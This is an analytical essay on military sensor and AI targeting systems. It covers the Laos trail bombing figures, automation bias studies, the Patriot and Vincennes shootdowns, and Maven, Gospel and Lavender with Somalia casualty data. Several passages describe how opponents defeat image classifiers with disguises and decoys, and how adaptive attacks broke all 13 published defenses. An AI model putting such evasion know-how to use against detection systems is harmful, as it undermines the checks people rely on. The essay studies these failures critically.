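In an invented example, 100 trucks set out in one season and the system sees them all. Fifty travel in the open, and aircraft destroy 40 percent of them. The other 50 have partial cover, and aircraft destroy 10 percent, for a total of 25 trucks destroyed. The next season, 40 of the trucks with partial cover switch to an undiscovered road, and 20 additional trucks join them. The system now sees 60 trucks, and aircraft destroy 21. If the enemy also sets out ten dummies and crews report destroying eight, the reported total rises to 29.

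| | First season | Second season | Second season, with dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks that set out | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Trucks and dummies seen | 100 | 60 | 70 |
| Reported kills | 25 | 21 | 29 |
| Reported kill rate | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Real kill rate | 25% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Trucks that get through | 75 | 99 | 99 |

A headquarters looking at the second season would see traffic down by 40 percent and a better kill rate, and might well conclude that the bombing was scaring drivers off the road. (The last column is generous to the system, since it assumes that attacking dummies cost no attacks on real trucks.) Leaving the dummies aside, the relation is

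$$\text{real kill rate} = \text{reported kill rate} \times \text{share of trucks seen}$$

In the second season, the system reports a rate of 35 percent but sees only half the trucks, so the rate for all trucks is 17.5 percent. The system can measure the reported rate every night, but it can't measure the share of trucks it sees, because it would have to count the trucks it doesn't see.

### The missing roads of 1972

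Before the North Vietnamese invasion of March 30, 1972, the Seventh Air Force added up its figures for the previous four campaigns while planning Commando Hunt VII. It estimated that 135,360 tons of supplies had entered Laos, that aircraft had destroyed 99,494 tons, that the enemy had used 53,304 along the way, and that 15,290 had left Laos. The last three figures add up to 168,088 tons, nearly 33,000 more than the first.

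The planners accepted the figures for entry and exit because they came from trucks that the sensors had counted. To make the totals balance, they cut the tonnage destroyed by more than a third. The cut was reasonable, since the destruction claims were probably too high, but trucks that entered Laos without passing a sensor could also have caused part of the gap. By treating the sensor counts as fixed, the planners missed a chance to check this. They concluded that the enemy's stockpiles could support only about a month of sustained combat and that its main forces could not significantly increase their activity.

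Throughout the five-month campaign, Task Force Alpha's data indicated that about 16 percent of the supplies entering Laos reached their destination. The figure looked normal because monthly estimates in earlier dry seasons had ranged from 10 to 25 percent. Then North Vietnamese divisions attacked with tanks, some of which had come down the trail.

American commanders had warnings from other sources. Hanoi had ordered some 5,600 trucks in 1971, depots near the border were unusually full, and by the end of January General Abrams was reporting that far more troops were infiltrating than a year earlier. Yet the estimate of supplies getting through did not change.

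That May, C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst at Pacific Air Forces headquarters, told General Clay that the failure came from assuming the sensors covered the road network adequately, not from the sensors themselves. In his account, "our monitoring system covered only a portion of the total available output system", namely the known roads that trucks could use. Colonel Thomas Mathews, who had commanded Task Force Alpha, agreed that the network had grown too large to put sensors at every exit. Route 29, one of the main supply routes, was discovered only during that last campaign, though Nalty thinks its oldest sections may have existed as early as 1968.

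Errors in the truck count could also cancel out. Captain Eugene Taylor studied four nights of data from March 1971 and found that at most 59.5 percent of the activations signaled a truck that the sensors had not already counted that night. Trucks that stopped for repairs or cargo dropped out of contact, then appeared again as new ones. So 100 counted trucks might be only 60. If another 40 were using an unknown road, the total of 100 would be correct, and comparing it with an outside estimate would not have revealed either error. Analysts could correct for double counting once they knew about it, but they found it much harder to estimate how many trucks they had missed.

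The claims data did show some signs of adaptation, however. Claims of trucks destroyed or damaged fell to 10,689 in Commando Hunt VII, about half the total for Commando Hunt V in the previous dry season. The average claimed by AC-130 gunships fell from about 8.9 trucks per sortie to 4.55. Thick cloud and a cut in the number of sorties probably explain part of the fall in the total. An officer who saw the lower total could not tell how much of the remaining drop came from fewer trucks and how much from better evasion.

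The Air Force also caught at least one such error in time to correct its final report. During the 1969–70 dry season, analysts realized that they had underestimated the supplies entering Laos by 38 percent, after discovering new pipelines and finding that important sensors near one of the mountain passes had stopped working early. Critics in Washington said that so large a correction cast doubt on the whole method. That is fair, but the correction also shows that the headquarters was looking for such errors.

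### When the opponent chooses the data

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a situation in which the data a model meets in use differ from the data it learned from. If *x* is an image and *y* is what it really shows, then

$$P_{\text{training}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

A new camera angle can cause such a shift, as in the Air Force's test with the two missile sensors. An opponent can cause a worse one by trying different disguises and keeping those that work, whereas snow affects easy and difficult images alike. A model's average error on last year's photographs is therefore a poor guide to its error on vehicles that an opponent has since disguised.

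Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test in which engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a detection system on marines walking around in front of it. They then challenged eight marines to reach the system undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, so its record showed no one approaching. This is an anecdote about one early system, and a current general-purpose vision model might well flag a moving fir tree as unusual. Still, the marines needed only a few minutes to think of behavior that the training data didn't cover.

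Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, described the same problem with military imagery in 2024. She said that many computer vision models had trouble recognizing an aircraft after someone put tires on its wings, as Russian crews had been doing.

Decoys reduce precision instead. Suppose a classifier flags 100 objects as launchers and 90 of them are real. If the enemy puts out 100 decoys and half of them fool the classifier, it now flags 150 objects, and its precision falls from 90 to 60 percent. Its confidence scores may not change, because a good decoy looks like the launchers in the training data. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) illustrates this problem with a hypothetical model that gives an 89 percent score for "hostile" to a Soviet-built T-72 driven by an allied army, because the T-72s in its training data belonged to the enemy. The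 essay argues that such a score measures how closely an object resembles the training data. That is slightly overstated, since scores can be calibrated to match real frequencies, but the calibration holds only until the opponent changes those frequencies.

The essay includes no test results, and nobody appears to have published figures from 2025 or 2026 on how a fielded military classifier copes with real camouflage and decoys. The best public measurements come from laboratories. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues examined 13 published methods for protecting classifiers, mostly of images, against deliberately altered inputs. They got around all 13 by designing an attack for each one, although most of the inventors had already tried to test their methods against attackers who adapt. Changing the pixels of a digital file is much easier than disguising a truck, so the result doesn't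 carry over directly, but it suggests that a defense's success against past tricks is weak evidence that it will work against new ones.

### What the Air Force changed

The Americans adapted too, sometimes well. From the first Commando Hunt campaign, they planted sensors beyond the points where bombs had cut a road. If the road still looked cut but the sensors detected trucks further on, the contradiction meant there had to be a hidden bypass, and the Americans sent reconnaissance planes to photograph the area.

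For the 1970–71 season, Task Force Alpha lengthened the sensor strings it used to direct strikes, from six sensors to eight. This improved speed estimates and helped the unit find new roads, because a convoy that vanished partway along a string had probably turned onto an uncharted one. In its wider sensor field, the unit stopped watching each road separately and instead laid bands of sensors across all the parallel roads at a natural bottleneck, including neighboring valleys where the enemy might build next. The following summer it extended some strike strings to 50 sensors or more, but these worked no better than strings of 18 to 24, and the extra length mainly gave drivers more road on which to find a turnoff.

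The gunship fleet also grew from 6 to 18 aircraft in about a year, and a few carried a 105 mm howitzer that could wreck a truck with one hit. The North Vietnamese responded by strengthening their air defenses. American estimates of the number of antiaircraft guns along the trail rose from about 700 in April 1971 to perhaps 1,500 in November, and surface-to-air missiles forced the gunships away from some of the busiest roads. Over eight days in January 1972, an estimated 240 vehicles escaped attack for that reason. The missiles also threatened the aircraft that relayed the sensor signals. On March 29, the day before the invasion, one relay aircraft moved its orbit 18 miles west, and mountains then blocked the signals from important sensors near Ban Karai Pass.

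Detectors do better against evaders who have few alternatives. The attackers at Khe Sanh had only a handful of approaches, whereas drivers on the trail gained another route whenever a new road was built. Detectors also benefit when evasion takes a lot of labor or time. In 1968 the Americans estimated that 19,450 engineers and laborers were keeping the roads open, and detours slowed the drivers, so the sensors and bombs burdened the North even on nights when they destroyed nothing. But the North could bear that burden. A group of Washington agencies estimated in 1970 that running, servicing and defending the trail took no more than 10 percent of its armed forces.

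The North Vietnamese, who were adding road every day, also adapted faster than the Americans, many of whose habits lasted for years. Colonel William Skliar, who ran the Seventh Air Force's control center during Commando Hunt V, complained that aircraft bombed essentially the same choke points every dry season, so the enemy knew where to put its repair crews and guns. Most American officers went home after a year, and few stayed long enough to master the whole campaign.

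### Whether retraining changes the balance

Software can change much faster than an air force's habits. A single update can reach every unit overnight, while the opponent has to repaint vehicles or rebuild decoys one at a time. Developers can also train a model on synthetic pictures of disguises nobody has used yet. The Air Force in Laos had no comparable advantages.

How much they help depends on where the delay lies. If an opponent changes disguise every *T* days and developers need *L* days to catch up, the model is up to date for a share of the time equal to

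$$1 - \frac{L}{T} \qquad (L < T)$$

Suppose opponents change their disguise every 30 days. Users take 15 days to notice that something is wrong, developers need 5 more to collect correctly labeled examples, and retraining and distribution take another 5. The model is then up to date only a sixth of the time. If retraining and distribution were instantaneous, that would rise to a third. If users noticed the problem in 5 days instead of 15, with the other delays unchanged, it would rise to half.

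Faster computers shorten retraining but do little to reveal that an opponent has adapted. Small Wars Journal recommends that friendly testers try to deceive a model before an enemy does, and that they have the authority to stop its deployment if they succeed. This would catch some disguises in advance, but only those the testers think of.

Decoys are probably easier to correct for than concealment. A missile that hits a wooden launcher leaves splinters, and once somebody recognizes them, developers have a labeled example of their model's mistake. If nobody sees a truck hidden in a forest, the archive has no record of it or, worse, contains a picture of the forest labeled as empty. Retraining on that picture makes the model more confident that no truck is there.

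## Why operators and institutions trusted the output

An officer who accepts one recommendation and a headquarters that trusts a whole program can both be overconfident, but for different reasons. The officer has a few minutes to weigh what is on the screen against whatever other evidence is at hand. The headquarters has months to look for evidence, but its budget and war plan depend on the answer. Psychologists can study the officer's choice in an experiment, but finding out why a headquarters believed something requires records, such as the many left by the Laos campaign.

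### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It can produce an error of commission, in which an operator acts on a false alert, or an error of omission, in which an operator does nothing because there was no alert. Omissions are harder to notice because nobody reports a convoy that passed without triggering an alert, whereas a pilot may report that aircraft bombed an empty road.

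Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. The same person can also trust the machine too much, for instance by accepting every alert about vehicles while dismissing every alert about people on foot. An operator's average level of trust therefore reveals little. It matters more whether trust rises and falls with the machine's accuracy.

An operator can follow wrong advice without being biased. If a system is right nine times in ten and the operator has no other information about the target, accepting its advice is the best choice available, even though it will be wrong one time in ten. A fair test of automation bias has to give people enough evidence to catch the error.

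### An experiment with West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The civilians came from an earlier survey of about 9,000 people in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

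Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using a guide to wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

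| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, share of all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept first answer despite or in line with right AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

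The paper's text also gives lower switching rates, 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for civilians, without explaining why they differ from the 14 and 23 percent in its tables. The lower figures probably use a larger denominator. Civilians' rates for AI advice (12.1 percent) and human advice (11.1 percent) add up to 23.2 percent, as they would if the researchers had divided each kind of switch by all rounds with advice. If so, civilians who received AI advice changed their answer about 24 percent of the time. On either measure, cadets switched a little more than half as often as civilians.

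Cadets took into account whether the adviser was described as well tested. On the lower measure, they switched 8.5 percent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent for one still in testing, while civilians switched 11.7 and 11.4 percent of the time. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made no significant difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' attention to testing as a sign that their trust is better calibrated. But in the experiment, the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets' habit is a good one only if the institution tests real systems honestly and tells operators the results.

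To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the picture against the guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians did. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Controlling for practice scores matters because civilians averaged 52 percent, about what guessing would produce, and a person who is guessing has little reason to resist advice.

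The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. It counts a participant as rejecting right advice if the participant did not switch to it, and finds that this happened far more often than following wrong advice, at nearly the same rate in both groups. However, the number of rounds in the comparison matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which includes those in which the participant agreed with the AI from the start. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds came with right advice, and their first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, then cadets already had the right answer in about 199 of those 258 rounds. They kept their first answer in 229, so only about 30 would be real rejections. That is 6 percent of the 516 rounds instead of 44 percent, though it is still about half of the rounds in which a cadet started out wrong and the AI was right.

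The experiment provides little evidence about combat. The participants were students filling in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, the cadets received a little course credit, and their mistakes harmed no one. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. The civilians had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, and most of them lived outside the United States. The design also couldn't detect errors of omission. Still, the experiment provides evidence that automation bias varies, and that future officers may be less prone to it than other young people. It is unclear whether West Point's training caused the difference, since the academy also selects its students.

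The larger survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI may be worse than none. Reliance on AI advice rose with people's familiarity with AI and their knowledge and experience of it, peaked at about the average level, and then fell. A short familiarization course could therefore make some soldiers rely on AI advice more.

### Better machines and less attention

More reliable automation can make automation bias worse. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The likely reason is that people stop checking a system that rarely fails. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary (Pfaff, 2026), discusses an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and others that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because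 frequent failures keep users alert. Operators who mostly watch displays may also lose the skills they need to take over.

The argument is correct only under certain conditions. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *m* is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator misses, then

$$\text{share of recommendations that are wrong and accepted} = e \times m$$

Suppose a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and its operator misses 30 percent of the errors. Then 3 percent of all recommendations are wrong and accepted. If an upgrade halves the error rate to 5 percent but the operator relaxes and misses 70 percent of the errors, the figure rises to 3.5 percent. If the upgrade instead cuts the error rate to 2 percent, the figure falls to 2 percent even with an operator who approves everything. An upgrade makes the outcome worse only if the share of errors the operator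 misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. An operator who already misses more than half of the errors can't cancel out a halving of the error rate, because that share can't double. But headquarters may respond to the improvement by assigning the operator three times as many targets, and then the number of accepted errors can rise even as their share falls.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

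The Patriot is an American air-defense system whose computer tracks and classifies flying objects and can fire at them automatically. On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. A British board of inquiry found that the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications gear had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily consult anyone else. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defense. On April 2, after a Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

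The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined these cases in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) and found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Such training makes sense for a mass missile attack, in which hesitation could be fatal. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few missiles among so many friendly flights, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to endanger a friendly aircraft eventually.

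Automation bias in the crews only partly explains the deaths of the three airmen. Much of the crews' trust in the system had been built into their training program years earlier. The British board noted that this training had concentrated on recognizing generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. The crews also had little contrary evidence, little time, and orders that favored firing.

The USS *Vincennes* was an American cruiser equipped with Aegis, a combat system that combined radar tracks and other data. On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward them. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the ship's data tapes, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian air route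 and transmitting a civilian code.

Aegis recorded the airliner's correct altitude and code, but people had to read and interpret them. The large displays did not show altitude, so a sailor had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. One operator also reported a military code, which investigators thought might have come from another aircraft at the airport. The investigators suggested that the crew, expecting an attack, had unconsciously interpreted the data to fit that expectation. The crew acted against correct data, but probably never decided to distrust the machine. Kahn and colleagues overstate what Aegis did when they present this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output.

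A Patriot crew told to question the computer might have saved the Tornado, but the *Vincennes* crew needed to rely more on what their computer had recorded. A general instruction to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Checking the raw track again might have helped both crews, if they had believed they had time.

### Who assessed the bombing of Laos

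In Laos the operators often had more time, and many were skeptical, so the institution's belief needs another explanation. Part of it is that the Seventh Air Force directed the strikes and also estimated the enemy's supplies, losses and needs. According to Nalty, its analysts during the first Commando Hunt campaign counted each destroyed truck as a loss of 2.09 tons of supplies and each damaged one as 0.52 tons. They added tonnages for fires and explosions, then subtracted the total from the cargo they believed had entered Laos. For January 1969 they concluded that the enemy in South Vietnam had received less than the 43 tons a day they thought normal operations there required.

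Its estimate of enemy deaths was weaker still. The analysts assumed that air strikes had killed 5 percent of the 85,900 soldiers they believed had entered southern Laos, which gave 4,295 deaths. They then added deaths among drivers, gunners and laborers, based on the number and type of bombs dropped and the deaths each bomb was likely to cause, for a total of 20,723. Under this method the estimate rose whenever the Air Force dropped more bombs, even if those bombs killed no one. Nalty calls the result "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics", and the Seventh Air Force eventually stopped producing it but kept the tonnage method.

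After that first campaign, the headquarters also asked how useful the sensors had been. It received 159 replies from gunship crews, air controllers, its own staff and members of Task Force Alpha, the unit that ran the sensors. Of the respondents, 73 percent called Task Force Alpha's contribution valuable or highly valuable, and 35 percent called its intelligence entirely accurate. Only 4 percent said the intelligence had been wrong as much as half the time. However, gunship crews could not know what the sensors had missed, and some respondents were rating their own work.

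The Air Force had once used an outside check on its kill claims. American intelligence estimated how many trucks North Vietnam had left by subtracting those reported destroyed from those imported. Around the start of the first campaign, analysts realized that the communist countries could build about 50,000 trucks a month and easily replace any losses, which was a good reason to give up hope of exhausting the supply. But during 1969 they tended to compare kills with the number of trucks sighted rather than with imports, for which they still had detailed figures. This replaced an independent check with a figure from the same operation.

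### Welcome and unwelcome reports

During Commando Hunt V, in 1970–71, the commander of a special operations unit complained that forward air controllers, the airmen who found targets and guided strikes, were "telling commanders what they want to hear, not what actually is happening." One officer's complaint doesn't establish how common this was, but controllers had an incentive to report many burning trucks, which pleased everyone above them, rather than admit that a night's bombs had been wasted on an empty road.

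Headquarters also favored some sources over others. The CIA ran small "roadwatch" teams that hid near the trail and counted traffic. General David Jones, vice commander of the Seventh Air Force, found their reports slow and doubted their reliability. He preferred sensors partly because aircraft could bomb near them but not near a team. Captain Ron Myers, a briefing officer with the unit whose helicopters carried the teams, thought they found very good targets. His unit had the sites photographed and sent annotated pictures to headquarters, but, he said, "We never had any luck on this at all." Nobody who answered the questionnaire named roadwatch reports as the main influence on mission planning.

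Jones's objections were practical, and a late report is of little use for hitting a moving convoy. But a late report would have been nearly as good as a prompt one for checking the sensors, and the teams were among the few sources that depended on neither the sensors nor the aircrews. Headquarters judged the teams mainly on whether they helped aircraft strike, and so undervalued them as a source of ground truth.

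Some officers wanted to shift the balance further toward operations. General William McBride, who had commanded Task Force Alpha, visited its control center during Commando Hunt V and was impressed by how quickly it located trucks. He told the Seventh Air Force's chief of operations that intelligence had far too much influence there and operations too little. He wanted the center to direct more strikes, though there is no sign that he wanted to weaken assessment. Still, by July 1971 Task Force Alpha was moving toward strike requests based on sounds alone. An organization that uses its sensors mainly to direct strikes has less reason to use them to find its mistakes.

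Secrecy probably protected the figures too, but its effect is harder to demonstrate. The US government did not openly acknowledge the extent of its air war in Laos until March 1970. A Senate subcommittee had taken testimony on it behind closed doors the previous October, and the public later received a censored transcript. Secrecy kept journalists and most of Congress from examining the claims in the early years. Yet some legislators who heard about the sensors admired them. Senator Barry Goldwater, also a general in the Air Force Reserve, called them "one of the greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder." The CIA had full access to the secret material and challenged the claims, but this did not change the program.

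### Why doubt changed so little

Many Air Force officers questioned some part of the campaign or its figures, including Generals Slay, Keegan and Momyer and Colonel Skliar. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who worked in an air control center, described the truck claims of early 1971 as "impossible to prove" and "highly suspect". Even a former commander of Task Force Alpha, General Butcher, thought the unit "nice to have" but not essential.

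Several of these men gave their opinions only after the campaign, or after leaving their posts, so their doubts may have been weaker or quieter at the time. They also doubted different things. Skliar objected to bombing the same places every year, Slay to particular weapons and techniques, and Gallacher to the counting. Each problem seemed to have a fix, such as a new aircraft, a longer string of sensors or a stricter rule for claims, and the Air Force made many of these changes. Arguing that the whole campaign could not work was much harder for an officer whose job was to improve one part of it.

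The broader argument did reach the White House. In early 1969 Henry Kissinger asked the agencies involved 29 questions about the war, including how well the bombing in Laos was working. The CIA, the State Department and the Office of the Secretary of Defense were pessimistic. They argued that the enemy needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day in the South, which seemed certain to get through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military commands and the embassy in Saigon were more hopeful.

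Kissinger accepted the hopeful view. Nalty points out that it matched the administration's plan to withdraw American troops and leave the ground war to the South Vietnamese. In June 1969 Nixon announced the first withdrawal, of 25,000 troops, and the bombing was supposed to hold back an enemy offensive while the rest left. Nalty writes that "true debate proved impossible" once the withdrawal depended on the bombing.

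This may not have been strict overconfidence, because a government can continue a program it only half believes in if the alternatives look worse. In 1969 the alternatives included keeping more troops in Vietnam or resuming the bombing of the North. A later Pentagon review group could not determine how much the program's bombing delayed supplies or what effect the delay had, but it still recommended continuing. That recommendation was defensible as a gamble, but the administration then needed to describe it as a success, and optimistic figures helped it do so whatever their quality.

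Nixon's account of the South Vietnamese attack into Laos in early 1971 is an example of overconfidence that came from leaders rather than from the sensor data. General Abrams's headquarters estimated that the attack had reduced truck traffic south of the town of Tchepone by 20 percent. Nixon had at first believed the figure was 50 percent, and in a television interview on March 22 he said it was "perhaps 75 percent". After the South Vietnamese withdrew, the sensors detected slightly more southbound traffic than when the attack had begun, although some of those trucks were probably replacing supplies used in the fighting.

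Supporters of the bombing could also fit almost any event to their theory. Momyer took the quiet spring of 1971 as proof that the bombing had worked. After North Vietnam invaded in March 1972, Colonel Herman Gilster, who had analyzed operations for the Air Force, suggested that Hanoi might have attacked because the bombing was working and would soon leave its stockpiles in the South too small. Gilster may have been right, but if both a quiet spring and an invasion count as evidence of success, few results on the battlefield could have persuaded supporters that the bombing was failing. To test the theory, they would have had to define failure in advance, for example as a certain tonnage reaching depots in the South, and let someone else measure it.

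The invasion did change opinions in Congress. Joseph Addabbo, a New York congressman, asked how the Air Force could claim progress and request more money for sensors when the enemy had arrived without warning. The House Appropriations Committee reported that it was not impressed with the sensor program. But Nalty thinks the program ended more because commanders now needed aircraft and sensors for the battles in South Vietnam than because of congressional criticism.

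### Organization and equipment

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who served with a special operations unit in Iraq, offers a general account of such failures in *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020). He argues that the performance of a military information system depends less on its equipment than on how well the organization using it fits the problem it faces. A formal, standardized organization works well if the problem is stable and well understood. If the problem keeps changing, the same organization can become insulated, meaning that its staff get better at producing a picture that matches the outside world less and less. Looser organizations, in which users adapt their own tools, can cope better with change but may have trouble coordinating.

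One of his successful cases is the Royal Air Force's defense of Britain in 1940. Radar stations, ground observers and control rooms gave the fighter squadrons a common picture of German raids. The equipment was crude, but German bombers had to cross the sea toward a limited set of targets, and the fighters soon found out whether a raid was where the controllers had said. British pilots badly overclaimed, reporting 185 German aircraft shot down on September 15, about three times the real number. The controllers could still find the next raid because they relied on new radar plots and observers' reports, not on the pilots' claims.

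Lindsay contrasts this with the special operations unit he served with in Iraq's Anbar province in 2007 and 2008. The unit preferred raids against individual insurgents, so its staff collected information that helped them plan raids. They collected much less about the tribal politics that were then turning many Sunnis against al-Qaeda. Even if every entry in the unit's databases was accurate, a commander who consulted them would get a lopsided picture, with many people to capture and little reason to try something else.

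The Laos campaign looks much like an insulated organization. Its staff became very good at counting trucks on known roads while the enemy built other roads, and officers who studied rivers and pipelines struggled to get attention. Lindsay's account also explains why better computers did not help. They processed the same reports from the same places more quickly.

The theory's weakness is that it is easier to apply in hindsight. It may become clear only after an organization has won or lost whether the problem was stable and whether the organization was suited to it. Equipment also limited what was possible in Laos. The analyst C. V. Sturdevant estimated that reliable warning would have required many more sensors, far more reconnaissance and a larger control center, with prohibitive expense and loss of life. Even a perfectly organized Seventh Air Force could not have seen most of the trail,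 though it could have known and reported how little it saw.

Pfaff applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that armies should judge the combination of people, software and procedures by whether it notices change and revises its understanding. He considers the accuracy of the model alone too narrow a test. He offers criteria but no measurements, and he concedes that it is easy to measure whether decisions are faster but hard to measure whether they are better. Institutions are likely to choose the easier measure. In a 2025 collection from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, Jesse Crifasi summarizes recent research on AI in targeting and lists time as "the most compelling performance metric". A headquarters that adopts that metric will learn within days that its new software saves hours, but may not learn for months, if ever, whether it has been striking the right targets.

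## AI decision support in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

The best-known claims for the Pentagon's newest targeting software concern time and staff. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that 20 people using it at Fort Bragg had outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Both claims appear in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths in war. If 20 people supervised 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough, because Whitworth's count included targets dismissed as well as those chosen. But neither claim shows how many of the decisions were right.

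### What the software takes in and puts out

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for signs of militants with computer vision. Google worked on it until 2018, when its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. An officer can select a target on the screen, and the system suggests which unit should attack it, from what direction and with which weapon.

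Since late 2024 the system has also used Claude, Anthropic's large language model. For example, officers can ask for a list of radar stations ranked by importance. (After Anthropic refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the government barred it from military work and recruited OpenAI and others.) After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. This speeds up the step that is supposed to catch mistakes, but the new list will repeat the old errors if the damage reports come from the same sensors as the original list.

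In Gaza, Israel has used the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender, which rates people. Much of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 report by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to the report, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The score depended on surveillance data, such as whether someone shared a chat group with a known militant or often changed phones.

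| System | Takes in | Puts out | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Radar, satellite and drone images, communications, damage reports | A shared map, ranked target lists, suggested units and weapons | 20 people outperform 2,000; 1,000 decisions an hour |
| Gospel | Surveillance data about places | Buildings and other sites to attack | 100 targets a day, up from 50 a year |
| Lavender | Data on people's phones, contacts and movements | A score for each person | Tens of thousands of names within weeks |

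Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, gave the figures for the Gospel in a 2023 interview.

Public figures on accuracy are scarcer. Air Force Times puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 percent. Bloomberg published the same figure in early 2024, along with 84 percent for soldiers, so the 60 percent figure may describe software that Palantir has since improved. Airwars reports that accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert terrain. None of these reports defines accuracy, which could mean the share of real tanks that the software finds or the share of its flags that are correct. The two can differ greatly when targets are rare, as the earlier calculation showed.

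### Somalia before and after Maven

American special forces in Somalia began using Maven at Baledogle air base in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Shabibi's study for Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (2026), compared civilian harm in the two years before and the two years after that date. Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives the main figures. The deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

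| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. The rise is the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{79}{25} = \frac{153}{64} \times \frac{79/153}{25/64} \approx 2.4 \times 1.3$$

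If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike for the other 19. Even the change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap as large as the one Airwars found would still appear about one time in five.

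Maven could itself have increased the number of strikes, since the Pentagon built it to find more targets. But the United States changed its rules in Somalia at nearly the same time. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that strikes rose dramatically after President Trump designated parts of the country an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017. Maven arrived about nine months later. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. According to The Nation, they could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, whether or not that person threatened the United States, and fewer agencies had to vet the attack. Either change could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any software.

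US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 by March 2019. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) reports that the command instead attributed the increase to Somali forces finding more targets and fighting more often. Nearly all of the 2017 strikes must have come before Maven was in use.

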